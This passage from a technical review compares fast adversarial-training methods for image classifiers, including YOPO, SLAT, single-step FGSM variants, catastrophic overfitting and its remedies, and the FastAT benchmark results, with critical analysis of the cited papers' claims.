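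Using minibatch statistics for the attack as well removed the inconsistency, but training accuracy then rose to 88.0% on adversarial images, compared with 73.3% on clean ones, although adversarial images should be harder. Batch normalization makes each image's output depend on the other images in its minibatch. Because the attack and the training step used the same minibatch, the network could get information about the labels from those other images. Mei and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the attacked images between processors before training on them, which raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%.

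They also halved the weight of the noisy and attacked images in the loss, because each goes through the network twice, and rescaled the gradients so that all layers learned at similar speeds. The final method reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet with the same compute as standard training, which reached 76.2%. Full AdvProp reached 77.0%.

### Training without input gradients

Another approach avoids computing input gradients altogether. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, by Tiana Johnson and Donsub Rim, replaces the attack with a penalty calculated during the forward pass.

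The method relies on a property of the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. If *z* is the list of values entering a ReLU layer and *v* is the direction of the negative part of *z*, with length 1, then

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(z)=z-v\,v^{\top}z$$

The layer therefore only removes the component of *z* along a single direction. Applying this to every layer splits a network with *M* layers into a part that is the same for every image and a correction that depends on the image and acts along at most *M* − 1 directions. Johnson and Rim hypothesize that small adversarial perturbations exploit mainly these few directions.

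They tested this on MNIST, whose images have 784 dimensions, using a network for which the expansion gives seven directions. AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of the test images. Removing the part of each perturbation along those seven directions cut the success rate to 9.20%, while removing the part along seven random directions left it at about 25.4%.

For training, the program takes the difference between the values leaving and entering each ReLU layer and sends it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs switched off. The result, φ, shows how that layer's correction affects the output. The loss is then

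$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{M-1}L\big(f(x)+\gamma\,\phi_\ell,\ \hat y\big)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the network's output, ŷ its current prediction, γ a random number between −1 and 1, and λ the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if moving the output along φ would change the prediction. The program needs only the ordinary backward pass for the weights.

An epoch took 12.7 seconds, which is about 2.4 times as long as standard training, equivalent to 2.8 PGD steps, and 8.7 times faster than PGD-40. Johnson and Rim tested the method only on MNIST, measuring the radius as the length of the perturbation relative to the length of the image. They trained the defended networks for a radius of 0.075 and tested them with AutoAttack.

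| Relative radius | Standard training | New method | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The new method matches PGD training up to a radius of about 0.02, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the undefended network is almost as accurate there. At the training radius, the method is 1.2 points less accurate than PGD-3, which takes about the same time per epoch. The gap is wider under the ℓ∞ norm, where the method reaches 70.05% at a radius of 0.1 and PGD-3 reaches 86.47%. Johnson and Rim attribute the decline to the expansion, which is accurate only near the original image.

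They also chose their network from 25 random initializations by validation accuracy, and the time per epoch does not include the computation this required. They acknowledge that Free training and single-step methods still need less computation, and present their result as evidence that adversarial training is possible without input gradients.

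## Attacking only early layers or hidden features

YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once") gets several attack steps out of each backward pass, compared with one for free training, because it runs most of its attack steps through only the first layer of the network. Zhang and colleagues report that YOPO matches PGD training in a fifth to a quarter of the time. On CIFAR-10, much of that speedup comes from a shorter training schedule and a slow PGD implementation. For the same number of epochs, YOPO needs about two-thirds as much arithmetic as PGD-10.

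### How YOPO works

Zhang and colleagues split the network into its first layer, *f*₀, and all the later layers, *g*. The chain rule then splits the gradient that an attack needs into two factors:

$$\nabla_\delta L=J_0(x+\delta)^{\top}p,\qquad p=\nabla_{f_0}L\big(g(f_0(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

Here *p* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, and *J*₀ is the matrix of the first layer's derivatives with respect to the pixels. Computing *p* takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, while multiplying it by *J*₀ involves only one layer. PGD recomputes both factors at every step. YOPO-*m*-*n* computes *p* only *m* times per minibatch and takes *n* attack steps with each value:

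1. Run a full forward and backward pass on the perturbed images to get *p* and the gradient for the weights.
2. Keep *p* fixed and repeat this step *n* times, with the step size α and the projection Π defined as for PGD:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\big(\delta+\alpha\,J_0(x+\delta)^{\top}p\big)$$

3. Return to the first step with the new perturbation, until there have been *m* rounds.

The program then adds up the weight gradients from the *m* rounds and updates the weights once, with learning rate τ:

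$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{(j)},\,y)$$

The paper's formula uses the perturbation from the end of each round as δ⁽ʲ⁾. Following it exactly would take *m* + 1 full passes, but Zhang and colleagues count *m*, and their training times are consistent with *m*.

The attack steps need less computation because they use an outdated gradient. Suppose the loss rises as a colour value goes from 120 to 123 and falls after that. With steps of 2, PGD moves the value from 120 to 122, then to 124, then back to 122. YOPO may continue from 124 to 126, because its gradient does not reflect the falling loss until the next full pass.

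### Where the speedup comes from

Every full pass in YOPO computes weight gradients, so it takes three units of computation, where one unit is a forward pass. YOPO-5-3 makes five full passes per minibatch, which takes 15 units, 5 times as much as standard training. PGD-10 takes 23 units, or 7.7 times as much. The 15 steps YOPO-5-3 makes through the first layer add almost no computation, because that layer is a small convolution on three colour channels.

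By this count, YOPO-5-3 should be 1.5 times as fast as PGD-10. On a 34-layer Wide ResNet it was 5.7 times as fast, taking 476 minutes instead of 2,713. But Zhang and colleagues trained the PGD network for 105 epochs and the YOPO network for only 40. Per epoch, YOPO took 11.9 minutes and PGD took 25.8, so YOPO was 2.2 times as fast.

The rest of the gap seems to come from inefficient PGD code. YOPO-3-5 and YOPO-5-3 both take 15 first-layer steps but differ by two full passes, so the difference between their training times implies that each full pass takes 2.2 minutes per epoch. A PGD attack step took about as long, although it should need only two-thirds of the arithmetic, probably because the PGD program computed the weight gradients at every attack step and discarded them. A shorter standard run probably doesn't explain the high ratio of 11.6 between PGD-10 and standard training, because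 at 2.2 minutes per epoch the 233 minutes of standard training come to about 105 epochs.

| Source of the speedup over PGD-10 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Less arithmetic per minibatch (15 units instead of 23) | 1.5 |
| Slow PGD program | 1.4 |
| Fewer epochs (40 instead of 105) | 2.6 |
| Combined | 5.7 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that YOPO may need fewer epochs because it uses several weight gradients from each minibatch. They did not train a PGD network for 40 epochs, so their results cannot confirm this. The initial learning rates also differed. YOPO's was 0.2/*m*, applied to a sum of *m* gradients, or 0.2 times their average, while the PGD networks started at 0.05.

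The TRADES experiments are a fairer test because every network trained for 105 epochs. On a ResNet-18, TRADES with a ten-step attack took 633 minutes and reached 44.50% accuracy under PGD-20. Using YOPO-3-4 for the attack instead took 259 minutes and reached 46.13%. That is 2.4 times as fast, close to the 2.1 times expected from operation counts of 27 and 13 units. The YOPO version updated the weights using only the final perturbation, since adding up the gradients from earlier rounds did not help.

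On MNIST, the claimed speedup is much closer to what the pass count predicts. YOPO-5-10 reached the robustness of PGD-40 training within 250 seconds, while PGD-40 took more than 1,250. YOPO-5-10 needs 15 units of operations and PGD-40 needs 83, a ratio of 5.5. The saving is larger than on CIFAR-10 because MNIST training at a radius of 0.3 needs a long attack. Networks trained with PGD-10 had only 77.00% accuracy under a PGD-40 attack, compared with 96.56% for PGD-40 training and 96.27% for YOPO-5-10.

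### The argument from control theory

Zhang and colleagues derive YOPO from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time to minimize some quantity. They treat the layers of a network as moments in time, the activations as the system's state, and the weights as the controls. The loss is the quantity to minimize, measured at the end. An adversarial perturbation changes the system's starting state.

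Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that any optimal solution of such a problem must satisfy. Applied to a neural network, it introduces an auxiliary variable for each layer, called the co-state, and uses it to split the one large optimization problem into a separate problem for each layer. The co-state is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations, which the backward pass computes. The perturbation appears only in the first layer's problem. Given the correct co-state, finding the worst perturbation therefore involves only the first layer's weights, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack can concentrate on that layer.

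The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it does not justify keeping the gradient fixed. The theorem uses the co-state at the worst perturbation, which the attack has not found yet. The program has to use the co-state at its current perturbation, and this co-state depends on the weights and activations of every layer. As the perturbation changes, the activations change throughout the network and the stored gradient becomes less accurate. The theorem also assumes that each layer is a smooth function, which rules out ReLU.

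Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, worked out how much damage the outdated gradient can do. They analysed a version of YOPO that updates the weights using only the final perturbation. Their bound on the error of the attack has the form

$$\mathcal{E}(m,n)=A\,(1-c)^{mn+1}+B\,(n-1)^2$$

where *A*, *B* and *c* are constants for a given network and *c* is between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the total number of attack steps grows. The second comes from the fixed gradient. It is zero when *n* = 1, since the program then uses each gradient only at the point where it was computed, and the bound on *B* can grow very quickly with the depth of the network. More full passes always reduce the error, but more first-layer steps help only up to a point.

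Seidman and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training for ten epochs with *m* fixed at 5 or 10 and varying *n*. In both cases, robust accuracy fell quickly once *n* was too large. The bound is too loose to predict the best *n*, and its proof excludes ReLU networks and assumes the loss has a single peak within the radius.

The CIFAR-10 results also show that first-layer steps are a poor substitute for full passes. YOPO-3-5 and YOPO-5-3 take the same number of attack steps, but YOPO-5-3 was 4.9 points more robust on the Wide ResNet and 6.5 points more on the ResNet-18.

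This may be because both networks begin with a plain convolution. A convolution is linear, so its derivatives *J*₀ are the same for every image. If the split comes directly after that convolution, all *n* steps go in the same direction and are equivalent to one step *n* times as long. YOPO-5-3 with steps of 2/255 would then be a five-step attack with steps of 6/255, and YOPO-3-5 would be a three-step attack with steps of 10/255, which is longer than the radius.

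### Results and the link to Free training

Zhang and colleagues tested both CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255.

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD-20 | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 88.19% | 32.51% | 90.07% | 39.18% |
| PGD-5 | 86.63% | 37.78% | 89.65% | 43.85% |
| PGD-10 | 84.82% | 41.61% | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| YOPO-3-5 | 82.14% | 38.18% | 87.27% | 43.04% |
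| YOPO-5-3 | 83.99% | 44.72% | 86.70% | 47.98% |
| Free-8 | not tested | not tested | 86.29% | 47.00% |

YOPO-5-3 matched or beat PGD-10 on robustness, with slightly lower clean accuracy. YOPO-3-5 was about as robust as PGD-5.

Free-*m* is nearly the same algorithm as YOPO-*m*-1, which takes a single attack step for each full pass. The main difference is that YOPO updates the weights only after it has finished with the minibatch. Zhang and colleagues prefer this because of momentum, which mixes earlier updates into the current one. They warn that building up momentum over several versions of the same images causes serious overfitting.

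In practice, Free training and YOPO perform about equally well. Shafahi and colleagues measured 48.03% accuracy under PGD-20 for Free training and 47.98% for YOPO-5-3, using networks of the same size and the same batch size.

The two methods also need about the same compute. On CIFAR-10, Free training makes as many full passes as 205 epochs of standard training, and YOPO-5-3 makes as many as 200. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless measured training times of 667 minutes for Free-8 and 476 for YOPO-5-3. They ran the public Free code, so if they kept its schedule, the gap probably comes from the software.

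### Perturbing hidden activations

Other methods perturb the activations of hidden layers, often called latent representations, as well as the pixels. Park and Lee (2021) do this in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* to stabilise training with single-step attacks. Such training is fast, but the model can suddenly lose all robustness to PGD. Their method, SLAT, needs the same forward and backward passes as FGSM training.

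SLAT starts with one forward and one backward pass on the clean images. On its way to the pixels, the backward pass also computes the gradient for each hidden layer, so these gradients need no extra compute. For the input and two early hidden layers, the program calculates

$$\delta_k=\eta_k\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_k}L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where *h*ₖ is the list of activations at layer *k*, with *h*₀ the image itself, and ηₖ is the size of the perturbation. A second forward pass adds all three perturbations, each at its own layer, and a second backward pass updates the weights. The total is five units, a cost multiplier of 1.7.

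To see why this might help, suppose that the loss is roughly linear in each perturbation. Since each δₖ follows the sign of the gradient, the loss on the perturbed network is approximately

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_{k}\eta_k\,\big\|\nabla_{h_k}L(\theta,x,y)\big\|_1$$

The second term adds up the absolute values of the gradients, so training pushes those gradients towards zero. Park and Lee argue that this also makes the loss less curved, which would make a single attack step more reliable. The claim about curvature depends on an approximation that ties curvature to the size of the gradient, but a function can have a small gradient and still curve sharply. Their measurements support the conclusion, since SLAT networks had smaller gradients than networks from the other methods at all three perturbed layers, and the loss was almost linear in the direction of the attack.

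Park and Lee compared several methods on a 28-layer Wide ResNet at a radius of 8/255. FGSM with gradient alignment adds a penalty that keeps the gradients at neighbouring points similar.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, minutes | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 84.86% | 48.65% | 383 | 26.00% | 18.78% |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 82.88% | 46.22% | 298 | 24.07% | 18.34% |
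| SLAT | 85.91% | 44.62% | 105 | 23.02% | 16.38% |
| Free-8 | 76.57% | 41.02% | 119 | 18.67% | 6.06% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 82.35% | 32.79% | 63 | 13.94% | 13.94% |
| FGSM | 87.42% | 0.00% | 101 | 0.00% | 6.63% |

SLAT took 27% of the time of PGD-7 training, and its robust accuracy was 2.4 to 4 points lower. Perturbing the hidden layers makes training more reliable than FGSM training but not faster, since SLAT took about as long.

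The YOPO figures are weak evidence against the method. YOPO-5-3 took about half as long as Free-8, although both do the same arithmetic per full pass, so the YOPO network probably got about half as many passes. The Tiny-ImageNet row also repeats the CIFAR-100 clean and AutoAttack accuracies exactly, which suggests a copying error in one of the two rows.

### Hidden perturbations and attacks on the input

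Robustness to hidden perturbations does not guarantee robustness to attacks on the input, because a small change to the pixels can move some activations by more than the hidden radius. Park and Lee set that radius to 8/255 for every layer, the same as for the pixels, although activations are not on the same scale as colour values. SLAT also trains on some hidden perturbations that no image within the pixel radius can produce.

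Park and Lee's own tests show that the link can fail badly. They used the same input perturbation in every run and changed only which hidden layers they perturbed. The Wide ResNet has four stages, and they added each hidden perturbation at the end of a stage.

| Hidden perturbations after | Clean accuracy | PGD-50, ten restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 and 2 (SLAT) | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% |
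| Stages 3 and 4 | 84.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All four stages | 81.41% | 47.3% | 43.58% |

With perturbations only in the later stages, the network had no robustness to attacks on the input. Park and Lee conjecture that the loss mainly needs to be close to linear from the early layers onwards, because that part of the network contains all the later layers. Perturbing a late layer does not smooth the layers before it, so only FGSM training protects them.

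*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that image classifiers trained with PGD to resist input perturbations remain highly vulnerable to perturbations of their hidden layers, and that further training on hidden perturbations makes the whole network more robust. The further training comes on top of PGD training, so it adds compute. In language models, researchers perturb hidden activations mainly to guard against harmful behaviour that particular inputs might trigger.

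### Evidence from a later benchmark

Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark does not include YOPO or SLAT, but it overlaps with Park and Lee's comparison, so it can be used to check their results indirectly.

The two studies agree closely on gradient alignment. On CIFAR-10, Park and Lee found it 2.4 points less robust than PGD under AutoAttack, at 78% of the training time. Pan and Yao found it 2.5 points less robust than PGD with weight averaging, at 80% of the training time. Free training was 7.6 points less robust than PGD in the first study and 6.2 points in the second.

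Results for FGSM with a random start differ between studies. It collapsed to 0.44% accuracy under AutoAttack in Park and Lee's runs but averaged 43.09% in the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. SLAT's advantage over other single-step methods may therefore depend heavily on the training settings. Its gap of about 4 points to PGD on CIFAR-10 is easier to believe.

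## Training with single-step attacks

Single-step training replaces the multi-step inner attack with one FGSM step, which cuts the cost multiplier to 1.7, from 7.7 for PGD-10. Most researchers dismissed the idea for years because networks trained with FGSM had no resistance to PGD. In 2020, Wong and colleagues got it to work on CIFAR-10 with a random start and a slightly longer step. But training can still collapse partway through a run, and most researchers working on the method since then have tried to prevent the collapse without adding back the computation the single step saves.

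### The random start and the longer step

Before each weight update, the program draws a random start η, with every value between −ε and ε, and takes one step from there:

$$\delta=\operatorname{clip}\big(\eta+1.25\,\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)),\ -\epsilon,\ \epsilon\big)$$

For a perturbation radius of 8, FGSM with a random start uses a step of 10. Suppose a colour value is 120 and its gradient is positive. Plain FGSM always moves it to 128. With a random start of 123, the step takes it to 133, and the attack then clips it to 128. With a random start of 113, the step takes it only to 123. About five-eighths of the values end up 8 away from their original value, and the rest end up between 2 and 8 away.

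Wong and colleagues tested several variants on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, using an 18-layer residual network and a PGD-50 attack with ten restarts.

| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

A step of 16/255 is twice the radius, so every value of the perturbation ends up at the full radius wherever it started. Plain FGSM has the same effect, and the networks trained with these two methods had no robustness.

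Tramèr and colleagues had already used random starts in 2017. They started each input value half the radius above or below the original and then took a step of half the radius, which leaves every value either unchanged or at the full radius. Wong and colleagues reran that version on MNIST with ten random seeds, and its robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. A uniform random start with a full step averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. Wong and colleagues concluded that the training perturbations need to cover the whole range within the radius.

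They also claimed that their method was as effective as PGD training. It matched the 45.80% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD-7. However, when Wong and colleagues trained their own PGD-7 network with the same architecture and engineering shortcuts (a cyclic learning rate and low-precision arithmetic), it reached 50.69%. That network took 69 minutes to train and the FGSM network took 12, so single-step training was 5.7 times as fast but 4.6 points less robust. The difference in speed was smaller when the goal was only 45% robust accuracy. PGD-7 reached that level in 17.5 minutes and FGSM in 6.3, because PGD training needed fewer epochs.

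The FGSM networks' robustness does not come from hiding gradients from the attack. Wong and colleagues used exact verification to find the percentage of MNIST test images that no perturbation within a radius of 0.1 could make the network misclassify. It was 96.8% for FGSM training and 96.7% for training with a 40-step PGD attack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named the collapse catastrophic overfitting. Within an epoch or two, the network's accuracy under PGD drops to about 0%, even on the training images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines gradually.

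Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. All three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. The usual training logs would not show this collapse, because the network still resists the FGSM attack it trains on.

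Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights more often. The drop took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Clean accuracy probably rises because the training attack no longer works, so the network is in effect training on clean images.

The simplest safeguard is to run a stronger attack periodically. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one minibatch of training images and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. This adds only about half a percent to each epoch's computation. It rescued the two failed variants in the table, but because training ended early, they reached only 38.86% and 40.38% robust accuracy, with clean accuracy around 71%. The test attack also has to be strong enough to detect the collapse.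 In Pan's run, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% during the collapse, while PGD-10 broke the network.

### Why one step stops being enough

The leading explanation is that the loss stops being close to linear within the radius, so a single long step can overshoot. A second-order approximation makes this precise. Let *g* be the gradient at the image, *p* its sign and *H* the matrix of second derivatives. A step of size α then changes the loss to about

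$$L(x+\alpha p)\approx L(x)+\alpha\,\|g\|_1+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^{\top}Hp$$

If the curvature term *p*ᵀ*Hp* is zero, the largest step is the best one. If it is negative, the loss peaks at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\|g\|_1}{-\,p^{\top}Hp}$$

and falls back to its original value at 2α*. For example, if the peak is at 3/255, any step longer than 6/255 makes the image easier for the network than the clean one.

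*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these "abnormal adversarial examples" and reports that a few appear before the collapse. Training on them does not discourage the curvature that produced them, and *SORA* (ICML 2026) argues that it makes the curvature worse.

The *SORA* experiments also measured the accuracy of a collapsed network against FGSM perturbations of different sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but much lower at 2/255. The network had learned to resist perturbations of the size it trained on but few smaller ones. Wong and colleagues saw the same pattern with PGD, whose perturbations tended to stay further inside the radius against a collapsed network than against a robust one.

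The timing supports this explanation too. *SORA* introduces PertAlign, the cosine between the gradient at the start of the attack and the gradient at the attacked image. It is close to 1 if the loss is nearly linear. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Pan measured a similar cosine, between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction, and it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

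None of this explains why the curvature appears. Pan looks for the cause in the weights. Moving in a straight line from the running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its value. Training therefore has almost no tendency to undo the change. Pan argues informally that random noise in the gradients causes the weights to drift, but says this does not hold for plain FGSM, where the drift has a consistent direction.

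Other papers look at what the network has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a trigger pattern planted in its training data. These accounts are compatible with the loss of linearity, but it is unclear whether any of them describes the cause or just another symptom.

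### What the remedies cost

GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, is the gradient-alignment penalty from Park and Lee's comparison. It targets the loss of linearity directly, by adding this term to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

The term is itself made of gradients, so the weight update has to differentiate a second time, which is slow.

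ELLE avoids the second differentiation. It picks two random points within the radius and a third point on the line between them. It then penalizes the difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the first two. This takes three additional forward passes.

N-FGSM changes only the noise. It draws the random start from a range twice as wide as usual, up to 2ε in either direction, then takes a step of size ε and does not clip the result. With a radius of 8, a colour value of 120 can end up anywhere from 96 to 144. This makes the perturbations much more varied without adding any passes through the network. ZeroGrad takes similarly little computation. It skips the pixels with the smallest gradients, whose signs are most likely to be wrong by the end of the step.

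Another group of methods regularizes the network's output. NuAT penalizes the difference between the outputs for clean and attacked images, measured over the whole batch by the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). This penalty requires a forward pass on the clean images and a larger backward pass. AAER penalizes only the abnormal examples, using outputs that the training step has already computed.

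### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on fast methods usually use their own networks and schedules, so their results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao released their FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to avoid this problem. They ran all 21 methods in one codebase, using a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet, with a radius of 8/255, 100 epochs, a batch size of 128, three random seeds and no additional data. They kept the version of each network with the best accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for some of the methods, with standard deviations for CIFAR-10.

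| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, seconds | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 26.90% | 19.77% | 28,573 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 14.41% | 10.20% | 15,309 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 26.64% | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 | 26.20% | 18.74% | 10,000 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 | 25.37% | 17.87% | 35,944 |
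| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 24.86% | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94 ± 2.19% | 1,924 | 25.00% | 18.15% | 8,219 |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 21.44% | 17.04% | 28,575 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 21.42% | 16.33% | 8,129 |
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 | 16.62% | 14.87% | 8,109 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 | 21.21% | 18.81% | 19,270 |

LIET, which removes label information during training, comes within half a point of the best PGD result on all three datasets in about 40% of the time or less. FGSM-RS-CS, a variant of random-start FGSM designed for smoother convergence, is the fastest method on CIFAR-10. GradAlign is a poor choice on Tiny-ImageNet, where it takes 26% longer than PGD. FGSM-PGI, which starts from perturbations stored in earlier epochs, reaches 49.89% on CIFAR-10 but needs much more memory on larger images.

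Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or beat PGD training, but this depends on whether the PGD baseline uses weight averaging. They say they applied averaging to every method, yet they list PGD both with and without it. On CIFAR-10, 14 of the 18 single-step methods beat PGD without averaging, and none beats PGD with it. LIET on Tiny-ImageNet is the only single-step result on any dataset that beats averaged PGD, and its 0.11-point lead is within the variation between runs. If the single-step networks all used averaging, averaged PGD is the right baseline, and the best single-step methods nearly match it but do not beat it. Pan and Yao also helped design LIET, so an independent replication would be useful.

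The benchmark's protocol also hides some collapses. Plain FGSM scores 37.28% even though Pan's runs with the same settings collapsed around epoch 20, because the selection rule keeps the best network from before the collapse. Weight averaging also helps, since the ordinary weights collapsed in 11 of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs but the averaged weights collapsed in only four of those, 6 to 24 epochs later. This may be why random-start FGSM did much better here than in Park and Lee's experiments.

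Selecting models by PGD-10 accuracy can also fail. ELLE's figures are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Its accuracy under PGD-50 averaged 47.19%, so the run near 3% probably still had fairly high accuracy under PGD.

Pan later used the averaged weights as a remedy. If accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best, the program resets the weights to their running average. The benchmark already runs that test every epoch, so the reset itself takes no extra passes. Pan combined the reset with two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs, which bring training time to 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD.

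This method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. The last two results are slightly above those of averaged PGD. Without the reset, two of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The threshold has little margin for error. In one run, raising it from 8 to 10 points lowered accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, but Pan calculates that this is consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM, because its averaged weights drift as well.

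### SORA and the cost of tuning

SORA, the method, adjusts the length of the attack step to the curvature of the loss. It estimates the curvature from two gradients that training computes anyway: *g*, at the start of the attack, and *g*′, at the attacked image. The weight update needs only one more layer of the backward pass to get *g*′, as in Free training. The program calculates

$$v=\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1},\qquad \alpha^*=\min\Big(2\epsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

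and uses 2ε if *v* is 1 or more. If the loss is linear, *g*′ equals *g* and *v* is 1, so the step is as long as the method allows. As *v* falls, the step gets shorter. To avoid extra passes, the program uses a running average of *v* from earlier batches to set the step for the next batch. Each colour value then gets its own random step between 0 and α*, which keeps the network from overfitting to one size.

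On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its maximum after a few early batches, so only the randomness mattered. SORA and N-FGSM had almost the same accuracy under PGD-10, at 48.64% and 48.73%. The adaptive step mattered far more on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue, where removing it reduced SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%.

The table compares the methods at 8/255 on PathMNIST and on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of the ImageNet classes at full resolution.

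| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

The paper uses these results to argue that fast methods need a lot of computation for tuning, which the time for a single run doesn't include. If a method's settings suit only one dataset, anyone who uses it on another has to search for new ones. A grid search on PathMNIST found no setting that worked for some of the competing methods, and for others, the settings that worked there did much worse on CIFAR-10.

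Tuning can quickly use up the savings. In the benchmark, random-start FGSM takes 27% as long as PGD training on CIFAR-10, so trying four settings takes longer than one PGD run. PGD training also has settings to tune, but its results vary little between runs and it rarely collapses, so a poor choice does less damage.

NuAT's performance depends on its settings. Its usual penalty weight of 4 works for datasets with about ten classes. Pan used the same kind of penalty and found that a weight of 4 reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 11.2%, while a weight of 1.25, with the other penalty increased, gave 27.15%. NuAT's poor results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet in the benchmark may therefore be due more to its settings than to the method.

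SORA also needed tuning, and its paper reports sweeps over 27 combinations of three settings on each of three datasets. One of these was PathMNIST, where the two settings that control the adaptive step were calibrated. The competing methods mostly used the values their own papers recommend for other datasets, so SORA's 34-point lead on PathMNIST comes partly from tuning on that dataset. ImageNet-100 is a fairer test, and there SORA leads AAER by 1.4 points in robust accuracy and 9 points in clean accuracy.

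### Where single-step training still fails

Single-step training is most dependable at small radii. On the full ImageNet dataset, Wong and colleagues' method reached 43.43% robust accuracy at 2/255, about the same as Free training, and 30.18% at 4/255, compared with 31.08% for Free training. They did not test ImageNet at 8/255, but results on ImageNet-100 suggest that it would be much harder, since plain FGSM had no robustness there and the best single-step method reached less than 19% robust accuracy.

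At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM collapses and FGSM with a random start is unreliable, but several later methods are stable. Fewer methods are stable on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. For example, AAER adds almost no computation, and its N-FGSM version scored 47.38% on CIFAR-10, slightly below N-FGSM alone, and 22.74% on CIFAR-100. But on Tiny-ImageNet it averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, which suggests that two of the three runs failed.

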